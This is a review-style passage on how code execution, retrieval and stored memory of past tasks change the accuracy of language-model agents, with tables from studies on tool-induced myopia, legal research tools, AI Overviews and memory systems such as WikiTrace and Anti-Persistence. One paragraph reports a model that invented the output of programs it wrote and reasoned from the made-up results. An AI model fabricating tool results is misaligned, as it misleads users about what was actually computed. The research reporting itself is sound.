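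Lin and Xu found both gains and losses from code execution. On Omni-MATH, the model with code solved 79 problems (15.4 percent of the total) that the text-only model never solved, and failed nine (1.8 percent) that the text-only model had solved. It therefore gained 0.49 of the problems the text-only model had missed and lost 0.03 of those it had solved. Lin and Xu did not report how much results vary when the same model is rerun, but this can be estimated from their pass@k figures. If the text-only model's attempts were split into two batches of 128, each batch would on average solve about 13 problems that the other missed. Chance could therefore explain the nine losses, but the 79 gains are far more than it could produce.

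Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a change in behaviour. They offered Python to two Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer, without first training them to use it. In 400 attempts at BeyondAIME problems, the models almost never called the tool, yet accuracy fell from 54 to 50 percent for the smaller model and from 66 to 58 percent for the larger. The larger model's pass@4 also fell, from 79 to 68 percent. Because the models received almost no results from the tool, those results can't explain the losses. The added instructions about the tool probably disturbed the models' reasoning.

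Training a model only on examples that use code can do more damage. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy on BeyondAIME without tools from 54 to 34 percent, and 44 percent of the model's attempts reached the length limit before finishing. The model wrote programs in its reasoning, made up their output, and continued from the invented results. Cheng and colleagues brought accuracy back up to 49 percent by mixing text-only examples into the training.

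### Correct answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can also change the reasoning behind a correct answer. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes "tool-induced myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, it tests many cases and treats the pattern as proof, or searches numerically for a minimum that it should derive. Using code for an exact calculation within a complete derivation does not count as myopia.

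The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without the interpreter that each model's maker supplies. To examine the reasoning separately from the answers, they scored it only where the final answer was correct. They measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and had GPT-5 compare the solutions produced with and without the interpreter and pick the one with fewer errors.

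| Model | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with code | Missing steps, text only | Missing steps, with code | Comparisons won by the version with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
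| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |

With code, average accuracy rises from 37.8 to 43.3 percent, mostly because of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The share of missing steps also rises in every model, though by no more than about five points, and a valid solution can lose marks for differing from the reference. GPT-5 judged the text-only reasoning better for five of the seven models. The exceptions were o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, so a model can gain a lot of accuracy from code without its reasoning being judged worse.

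With code, models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra but more in logic, assumptions and choice of method. As the number of tool calls rose, most models' reasoning also got worse relative to the text-only version. Harder problems probably prompt more calls, so difficulty may explain part of this trend.

The researchers then read ten solutions per model that their measures had rated most suspicious and found myopia in 54 percent of them. That figure supports the measures, but it is not an estimate of how common myopia is in ordinary use.

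Whether myopia matters depends on what the user needs. Lin and Xu's polygon program checks only for a sign change between the two ends of each of two ranges, so it would miss both solutions if an equation had two inside one range. A user who only wants the count may accept that risk, but the program does not prove the answer.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. When they instructed the model to treat code results only as hints, its reasoning was preferred to that of the ordinary version with code in 53 percent of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. When they fine-tuned it on pairs of better and worse solutions, its reasoning was preferred in 58 percent of comparisons and accuracy was 27.6 percent. However, a separate model that grades individual steps rated the reasoning under both remedies below that of the ordinary version with code.

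### Long chains of exact steps

Code has its clearest effect on problems that require many exact steps. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a puzzle that they could lengthen without withholding any information the model needed. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, reasoning means solving problems unlike those in the training data.)

The puzzle has a hidden rule made of many terms. Each term depends on three of 12 yes-or-no inputs and is true if all three are yes. A further input switches the term on or off. The rule's output is yes if an odd number of the switched-on terms are true. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples, and has to find the next term among 220 possible sets of three inputs. It works out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancels that contribution, which makes the new term easy to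 identify. With 255 known terms, this requires evaluating about 4,000 terms, and even a few slips can spoil the result.

Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, text only | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, text only | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
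| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to Sol 5.6 with code ended in server errors. Counting them as failures lowers its last score with code to 88 percent, compared with 1 percent in words.

Koplow and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from running the program, or from thinking in code or having the chance to revise an answer. They ran 500 trials with each of two smaller Qwen3 thinking models. After a model had solved a step with code, they left its program and the output in view, told it that it could no longer run anything, and gave it new examples for the next step. It could answer once and then revise up to three times. The models could not reliably carry out the program's steps in words. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 0.2 percent correct and ended at zero, and the 30-billion-parameter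 model stayed at 0.4 percent, while random guessing gives 0.45 percent.

In one sense, code only corrected errors in this experiment. Sol 5.6 solved every short version without it, so the model could already carry out the procedure. But by preventing slips, code took the model from almost never solving the long versions to nearly always solving them. Pass@k can't settle whether the long versions were within the model's abilities even without code, because with only 220 possible answers, random guessing would also succeed given enough attempts.

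The puzzle is artificial, and Koplow and colleagues scored single steps from a correct starting point rather than asking a model to recover an entire rule on its own. If each step had a 98 percent chance of success, independent of the others, all 255 steps would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

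## Does looking things up make an agent's answers more accurate?

Retrieval gives a model information it lacks by finding stored or published text and placing it in the context window before the model answers. Models usually answer more questions correctly when they can look things up. But they also get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without help, and some of their correct answers cite sources that don't support them.

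### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

Many products retrieve text once per question and then answer from it, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent can repeat these steps several times, choosing each search after reading the previous result. It follows the same steps when it searches records of its own past tasks.

Retrieval begins with a query, which may be the user's exact words or one the model writes. A query can be too vague, or so specific that it misses the document with the answer.

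A search program then ranks the documents. One common method, BM25, scores each document by how many of the query's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. Other methods compare lists of numbers that represent meaning, as some memory stores do. Both approaches measure how similar a document is to the query, but similar text isn't always relevant. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI tools for legal research, points out that the applicable rule can differ between places and periods. A court opinion may match a question almost word for word but come from a state whose law doesn't apply.

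Next, the scaffold inserts the top results, or passages from them, into the context window. It may leave out an exception that changes the answer if it inserts too little, and passages that only look relevant can mislead the model if it inserts too much.

Finally, the model answers from the text, and it can misread even a genuine source. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The product cited a real Virginia case as one of his, then described it as an appeal against a decision by a Judge Ellis. Judge Brinkema actually wrote the opinion, and Ellis had made an earlier decision in the dispute.

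A model can also read a source correctly but answer wrongly because the source is wrong for the question. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law on abortion, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Its citation led to a different case, which was real and still valid but described the old test. Errors like these are harder to spot than an invented citation, because the user has to open the source, read it and know whether it still applies.

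### Storing facts in weights or looking them up

In theory, a model can use more facts by looking them up than by memorising them. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that memorises a table of facts with one that learns to query a database. Each row of the table represents a person, and each column is an attribute such as birthplace.

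Their limit on memorising comes from counting. A model with *P* weights of *b* bits each can take at most 2ᵇᴾ different forms. Each possible table needs a different form, because one model can't give two different answers to the same question. Suppose the table has *N* people, and attribute *a* can take *V*ₐ values. The number of possible tables is then the product of all the *V*ₐ, raised to the power *N*. Taking logarithms gives

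*P* ≥ (*N* ÷ *b*) × Σₐ log₂ *V*ₐ

The number of weights therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of people. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits. They cite earlier work suggesting that language models store about two bits per weight in practice. At that rate, each person takes up about 16 weights, and a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 500 million people if it stored nothing else. Related facts take less room, so smaller models could memorise the table when members of the same family shared most of their attributes.

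Houliston and colleagues prove that a model with at most eight layers can answer questions about a table of any length if it can query a database. The model only has to identify which attribute the question is about, copy the person's name into a standard query, and copy the returned value into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people or values in the table.

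The proof assumes that every question follows a fixed template and that the database returns the right value for every correctly written query. These assumptions exclude most of the failures in the legal examples. The proof also shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will produce it.

The researchers trained very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, to find the smallest that could recall 95 percent of a table of facts. Without a database, each extra fact required about eight more weights. With a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

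Below that point, models memorised the table they were trained on, even though they could query it. On a new table they did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question. Above that point, they learned the general form of a query and could use tables they had never seen. This extends what a model can do, since it can answer questions about people who were not in its training data.

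Houliston and colleagues also taught between 500 and 50,000 facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Memorising the facts made the models worse at an unrelated test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Small models declined most, but even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query instead took fewer than 20 training steps and barely changed the models' scores on that test. However, querying makes each answer slower, because the model has to write a query and wait for the result.

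### When the second search depends on the first

Some questions require more than one search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The first search finds the director's name. The second has to include that name, so the model can't write it until it has read the first result. If each attempt allows only one search, the model never reaches the second, however many attempts it gets.

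The researchers therefore measure success with two limits instead of one. PASS@(*k*,*T*) is pass@k with each attempt limited to *T* rounds of tool use. They made 64 attempts at each question. If *c* of the 64 succeeded, the estimate is

PASS@(*k*,*T*) = 1 − C(64 − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(64, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A question with two successes in 64 attempts scores 0.44 for *k* = 16 and 1 for *k* = 64.

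Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 100 two-step questions like the one about the director. For each question, the model could search ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. Each search used BM25 and returned one paragraph.

With no search, the model answered three of the 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts. With one search it answered 67, with two it answered 76, and with five it answered 77. The 67 answered with one search is far more than we would expect from the argument about the director, so many of the questions must have had a shortcut. The model may have remembered one of the two facts from training, or guessed an answer such as a nationality from a short list of likely ones. The second search still mattered for some questions. The model did no better in 64 attempts with one search each than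 in 16 attempts with up to five.

The study mainly compared two ways of training the model to search. One version learned by imitating 200 worked examples, and the other learned by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions, with a reward for each correct answer. The researchers also tested all three versions on 100 comparison questions, where the model can write both searches from the question alone. The table gives percentages with up to five searches per attempt.

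| Model | Two-step, one attempt | Two-step, 64 attempts | Comparison, one attempt | Comparison, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 77 | 18.6 | 82 |
| Imitation | 27.4 | 73 | 39.8 | 85 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 81 | 27.8 | 86 |

On two-step questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning was slightly less likely than the original to succeed on a single attempt, but over repeated attempts it solved more questions at least once. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning widened the range of questions the model could solve, while training by imitation narrowed it.

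The counts are too close to establish the first half of that conclusion. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five two-step questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. After imitation, it gained three and lost seven. If a changed result were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as the one for reinforcement learning would occur about 22 percent of the time. The figure for imitation's split is about 34 percent. The evidence for a difference between the two trained versions is stronger. Nine questions were solved only by the version with reinforcement learning and one only by the version with imitation, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

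Other results in the study show how easily the counts move by a few questions. To check that training on searches had no effect elsewhere, the researchers also gave all three versions 100 mathematics problems with no search tool. The imitation version solved 89 and the original 84, a larger gap than the four questions between the reinforcement learning version and the original on two-step questions. At 85 percent of the way through training, the reinforcement learning version solved 78 two-step questions, only one more than the original. Luck can also affect whether a model solves questions it rarely gets right. The researchers trained each version once, so a second training run might change the order.

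Each single-attempt result is based on 6,400 attempts, so sampling error affects it much less. On comparison questions, imitation raised the success rate from 18.6 to 39.8 percent, but the number of questions solved at least once rose only from 82 to 85, so most of the improvement was in reliability. The original model's success rate fell from 31.6 percent with up to two searches to 18.6 percent with up to five, perhaps because the tighter limit made it stop searching and answer.

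Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from reinforcement learning mainly to better use of the text the model finds. In the five questions solved only after training, the original model's first search had found the right paragraph, but the model then repeated its first question in different words, picked out the wrong name, or wrote too narrow a second query. The researchers tested the explanation directly by having both models answer from each model's search results, but the test was inconclusive because every combination produced 10 to 12 correct answers out of about 80.

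### Correct answers lost with search

Access to search can change a model's answer even when the model could have answered correctly without it. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model that can read images. It answered 11,572 questions about pictures, maps and diagrams, first without tools and then with web search, a tool for opening web pages, and Python. They also tested a version that could pause to reconsider. The table gives percentages of all questions, and "right to wrong" means right without tools and wrong with them.

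| Question set | No tools | With tools | Right to wrong | Tools and reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSVQA | 64.9 | 66.6 | 11.2 | 67.9 |
| EXAMS-V | 66.0 | 68.9 | 13.3 | 76.0 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | 65.5 | 68.4 | 7.5 | 71.2 |
| VisualSimpleQA | 55.2 | 65.6 | 9.0 | 73.1 |
| WikiVQABench | 74.4 | 76.0 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| WorldVQA | 36.3 | 36.3 | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| All questions | 57.8 | 60.1 | 9.7 | 64.7 |

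With tools, the model's overall accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, even though 9.7 percent of the questions went from right to wrong. About 12 percent must therefore have gone from wrong to right. The model solved roughly 28 percent of the questions it had previously missed and got wrong 17 percent of those it had previously answered correctly.

Pan and colleagues did not separate the effect of the tools from chance. They ran each condition three times but did not report how many answers changed between runs of the same condition, so the 9.7 percent is an upper estimate of the harm. On WorldVQA, accuracy was 36.3 percent both with and without tools, so about as many answers improved as got worse. Search may have helped and harmed equally often, or the model's answers to these questions may vary from run to run. On VisualSimpleQA, however, about 19 percent of answers improved and 9 percent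 got worse, a difference that chance alone would not explain.

The researchers also combined two attempts at each MSEarth-MCQ question by having the model read both and write a final answer. Combining two attempts with tools gave 68.9 percent accuracy, and combining one with tools and one without gave 69.4 percent. If the model without tools had regularly found answers that the model with tools missed, mixing the two should have helped more. A second model, Kimi-K2.5, gained more from mixing, rising from 67.1 percent to 68.9 percent, but the researchers ran it only once per condition.

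At least some reversals come from misleading search results. One question showed a geological map with a large area labelled "Ironstone mined" and asked about mining methods. Without tools, the model correctly associated the area with longwall mining, in which miners remove a long face of rock in one continuous operation. With tools, it ran five searches, which returned that fireclay occurs alongside coal and that longwall mining is common for coal. It then chose the answer for fireclay, although the area was labelled as ironstone.

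Access to tools also shortened the model's reasoning by 60 to 90 percent per turn, which resembles the narrowed reasoning that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found when models used code. Pan and colleagues do not claim that shorter reasoning caused the wrong answers.

To address this, Pan and colleagues gave the model an extra action that it can take at any point. The action starts a separate call to the same model, with external tools switched off, to re-examine the image and compare it with the evidence found so far. On the map question, this call restored the correct answer. Across all questions, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 64.7 percent, and the model wrote only about 5 percent more reasoning. Pan and colleagues did not count how many of the reversed answers the call recovered, so some of the gain may come from questions the model had missed both with and without tools.

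Some of the gain also came from just offering the action. When the researchers replaced the second look with a placeholder message, accuracy on VisualSimpleQA still rose from 65.6 to 71.0 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for the full method. On WorldVQA, the placeholder accounted for less than a third of the gain. Another way of encouraging more thought, a notepad that only repeated the model's thoughts back to it, lowered accuracy on WorldVQA from 36.3 to 26.6 percent.

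### Error rates of products that use retrieval

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which some vendors had advertised as a way to avoid hallucinations. They put just over 200 questions to three products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, even if the answer itself was correct.

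Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, either didn't answer or cited no source for more than 60 percent. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's product appears to have used GPT-4, so the drop from 43 to 33 percent is the study's closest comparison of the same model with and without retrieval.

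These rates depend on the questions. Magesh and colleagues chose many that are hard for retrieval, including questions about overturned cases and 22 that rested on a false premise. The products have also changed since the study, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions.

A newer test, which did not include those two products, had better results for legal AI. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Factual accuracy made up half of each score (Robbie, *AI outperforms lawyers in legal research, new study reveals*, 2025). The AI products matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform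 Lawyers*, 2025). On the more complex questions, however, the lawyers scored nine percentage points higher on average (Legal Cheek, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, 2025).

Several leading vendors stayed out of the Vals test. At least one other took part and then withheld its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore be better than those of legal products in general.

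The most detailed recent figures concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test by the AI company Oumi for the *New York Times*. The test used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi used one language model to check whether each overview answered correctly and another to check whether the cited passages supported every claim in it.

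Oumi could check 1,609 overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 model in early 2026. About 91 percent gave the correct answer, but only 39 percent were also fully supported by the passages they cited. Another 52 percent were correct but contained at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, and the model may have used other parts of the page or sources it didn't cite.

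For 158 questions, Oumi could compare these overviews with earlier ones written by Gemini 2. The share with a correct answer rose from 89 to 94 percent, a gain of only about eight questions. The share that was both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. A newer model can therefore be correct more often while its answers become harder for readers to check.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people usually search for. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it built the model that judged the sources and promotes the technology behind it. Its staff found that this model had made few mistakes, but they checked only 25 correct overviews by hand. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the test also didn't examine whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary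 search results.

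## Does remembering past work help, or does it carry mistakes forward?

An agent can search records of its own past tasks as well as published text. This often helps, but the records include the agent's mistakes, and agents tend to copy what they find. The harm depends mainly on what the agent stores and whether it can check stored items before acting on them.

### From a finished task to a stored memory

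When a task ends, the scaffold can save the whole trajectory, have a language model write a short lesson from it, or store nothing. It may later merge, rewrite or delete what it has stored. An agent given a full trajectory has to work out which parts mattered, while an agent given a lesson depends on the model having picked out the right parts.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how closely agents copy their stored records of past work. Their three agents, built on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and classified attacks on a network. For each new task, an agent retrieved between one and four past tasks with their solutions. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

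Similar tasks often have similar correct solutions, so some of this resemblance would appear even if the agent ignored its memory. Experiments that changed what the agents stored provide better evidence. All versions began with the same 100 to 180 examples. The table shows the percentage of successful tasks.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
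| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the known correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every run did worse than agents that stored nothing new. When an agent copies a mistake from memory and stores the resulting run, that run becomes another bad example for later tasks. Using a language model to filter runs nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, but in driving the agent still did worse than if it had added nothing. The strictest filter, which stands in for a human reviewer, worked best on all three tasks, but it needs the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use rarely has.

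### Why a lesson is a guess

Developers often know only whether a run succeeded or failed. In a successful run of 20 actions, some actions were necessary, some made no difference, and some may have been mistakes from which the agent recovered, but all of them get the same label. A model that writes a lesson from the run therefore has to guess which actions mattered and under what conditions.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, give an example from ALFWorld, a household game played through text commands. In one training run, the agent's task was to look at a pencil under a lamp. By turn 4 the lamp was on and the pencil lay beside it on the desk, but the game continued until turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil and succeeded.

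ExpeL, a memory system, keeps a list of rules and revises it using successful runs. From this run and others, it produced a rule that the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp, either on the surface or in the agent's hand. The success label is consistent with that rule because the pencil was at the lamp when the game ended. But the rule doesn't account for the turns in which nothing happened, which are the only evidence that the agent has to hold the object.

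Later, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. It turned on the lamp with the vase still on the desk, declared the task finished, and failed. Without memory, it had solved the same task in all three runs.

Lee and colleagues collected 355 such failures from five memory systems. Each was a task the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and judged the cause.

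| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 |
| The memory was sound but did not cover this task | 41 |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound memory | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound memory and overlooked a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

The agent had followed a memory in 184 of the cases, or 52 percent. In one of these, a friend had texted to ask for an online order and a payment request. The agent completed both, then followed a stored lesson about replying to contacts and sent the friend a confirmation message. The task did not call for one, so the test scored the run as a failure.

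These counts depend on the judge's accuracy. It worked from the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure. The large group with no link to memory is unsurprising, because an agent that succeeds three times in a row can still fail the fourth time by chance.

### Keeping each lesson with its source

In the lamp example, the trajectory contained the evidence against the rule, but the agent saw only the rule. Lee and colleagues built a memory system, WikiTrace, that links each lesson to the trajectory it came from. For each past run, a language model writes a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons. Each lesson includes advice, the situations it suits, its source run and that run's outcome, with links to the summary and the complete trajectory. The system never edits or deletes a lesson, so two lessons can contradict each other.

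The agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its context window and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to open the source of any lesson that lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails.

The researchers tested this on eight sets of tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Besides ALFWorld, the tasks came from ScienceWorld (simulated school experiments), PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft), AppWorld (everyday jobs in simulated phone and web apps) and the shop in τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The table gives average scores out of 100 over three trials.

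| Task set | No memory | Lessons alone | Lessons linked to sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench shop | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| AppWorld, familiar apps | 75.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
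| AppWorld, new apps | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

Three existing systems, including ExpeL, averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to them because the researchers had to adapt them to the test. ExpeL, for instance, normally compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, but here it saw each task only once.

More than half of the average improvement from WikiTrace comes from the two PlanCraft sets. The 1.4-point improvement in the shop is smaller than the variation between trials. Memory helped much less on AppWorld tasks that required apps the agent had not seen in training.

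To explain the averages, Lee and colleagues measured gain and regression. They counted a task as solved without memory if the agent succeeded in at least two of three runs. In three more runs without memory, the agent failed these tasks 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent with lessons alone and 4.5 percent with WikiTrace.

The agent had already solved these tasks without memory, so failing them less often with memory than in a plain rerun is evidence that memory made it more reliable. Only WikiTrace had a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below the rerun's. Across all eight sets, the agent failed an average of 26 of the 649 tasks per trial with WikiTrace and 39 with lessons alone.

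On tasks the agent had usually failed, WikiTrace succeeded 35 percentage points more often than the rerun. Lessons alone beat the rerun by 27 points, and the existing systems beat it by 7 to 14. Luck on a second try can't explain a gain this far above the rerun rate, so the gain is evidence of new capability.

The evidence on range is weaker than the evidence on reliability, however. An agent that fails a task in all three runs could still have a success rate as high as 63 percent, so some of these tasks may have been within its range without memory. Running each task many more times without memory would show how many of them were.

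The agent's use of the sources gives some support to both interpretations. Its lead over using lessons alone was largest, at 17.3 points, when an action had failed and the agent searched old runs for a specific fact, such as how to write a command. In these cases memory may have supplied something the agent did not know. In 24 percent of the runs where it opened a source, the agent corrected a lesson it would otherwise have followed.

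But the agent chose when to open a source, so the runs where it did may differ from the rest in other ways. WikiTrace also did better than lessons alone in runs where the agent opened no source. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to question lessons may have helped by itself.

### What happens when an agent keeps rewriting its lessons

WikiTrace builds its memory once, from runs the agent made without memory. Many other systems update their lessons after every task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how these updates affect lessons that start from correct information.

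The researchers began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Each puzzle, modelled on the ARC-AGI tests, asks the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. They showed the model the same puzzles with correct solutions and had it revise its written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it solved all 19.

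They then repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, accuracy barely changed, but the model no longer solved 11 of the puzzles in any run. It solved the other 22 about 83 percent of the time. Memory had made the model more consistent on fewer puzzles, which the average alone would not show. By the tenth round, the model had lost most of that consistency too, solving the remaining 20 puzzles about 64 percent of the time.

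The way the researchers chose the puzzles may explain some of the losses. They picked puzzles that the model had solved without memory, but it might also miss a few of them in ten new runs without memory. Given the average accuracy, this would probably explain at most about five of the losses.

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of mistake. The model groups tasks that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and writes rules that fit too closely to the examples it has seen. These mistakes accumulate because each revision starts from the previous version of the lessons.

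Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. The researchers gave four of them full control of their memory for 400 steps, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, rose to 80, and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, which was still above its starting score. GLM 5.2 finished where it had started, at 22 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points lower than it started, at 18. Measuring from the peak of an uneven curve exaggerates the decline, but two of the four models ended below their scores without memory.

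### How a deleted error can come back

An incorrect lesson can survive even after the scaffold deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction. Suppose a refund agent stores the false rule that refunds never include tax. It issues several refunds without tax and records them as successes because nobody complains. A model that later reads those records to write new lessons may infer the same rule. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the records or any lessons already written from them.

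Wang and colleagues describe one round of this cycle with three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the records used to write a new lesson include a run in which the agent had seen a bad lesson. Let α be the chance that the new lesson is also bad, given such records, and let η be the chance that the system then stores it. The chance of producing and storing a bad lesson in this way is

*q* × α × η

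If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new lesson in ten will be bad and end up in memory.

The researchers propose Anti-Persistence, a design that makes η zero by never storing lessons. The agent keeps only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, it either reads similar trajectories directly or has a model write temporary advice from them. The advice can describe actions to imitate, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. The system discards the advice after the task.

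To choose among these four options, the system looks up the ten most similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln 10 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of those ten tasks in which the agent used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if writing the advice took an extra model call. More similar or recent tasks get more weight. The square root term is larger for options that the agent has tried less often. If advice on mistakes to avoid worked both times the agent used it, its score is 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. If reading trajectories directly worked three times in four, and those tasks carry equal weight, its score is 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13, so the agent asks for the advice.

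Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others, which stored trajectories, lessons or both. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went, and then attempted new tasks with the memory frozen. The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved after the last round, averaged over three repetitions. WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

| Model and task set | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
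|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
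| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
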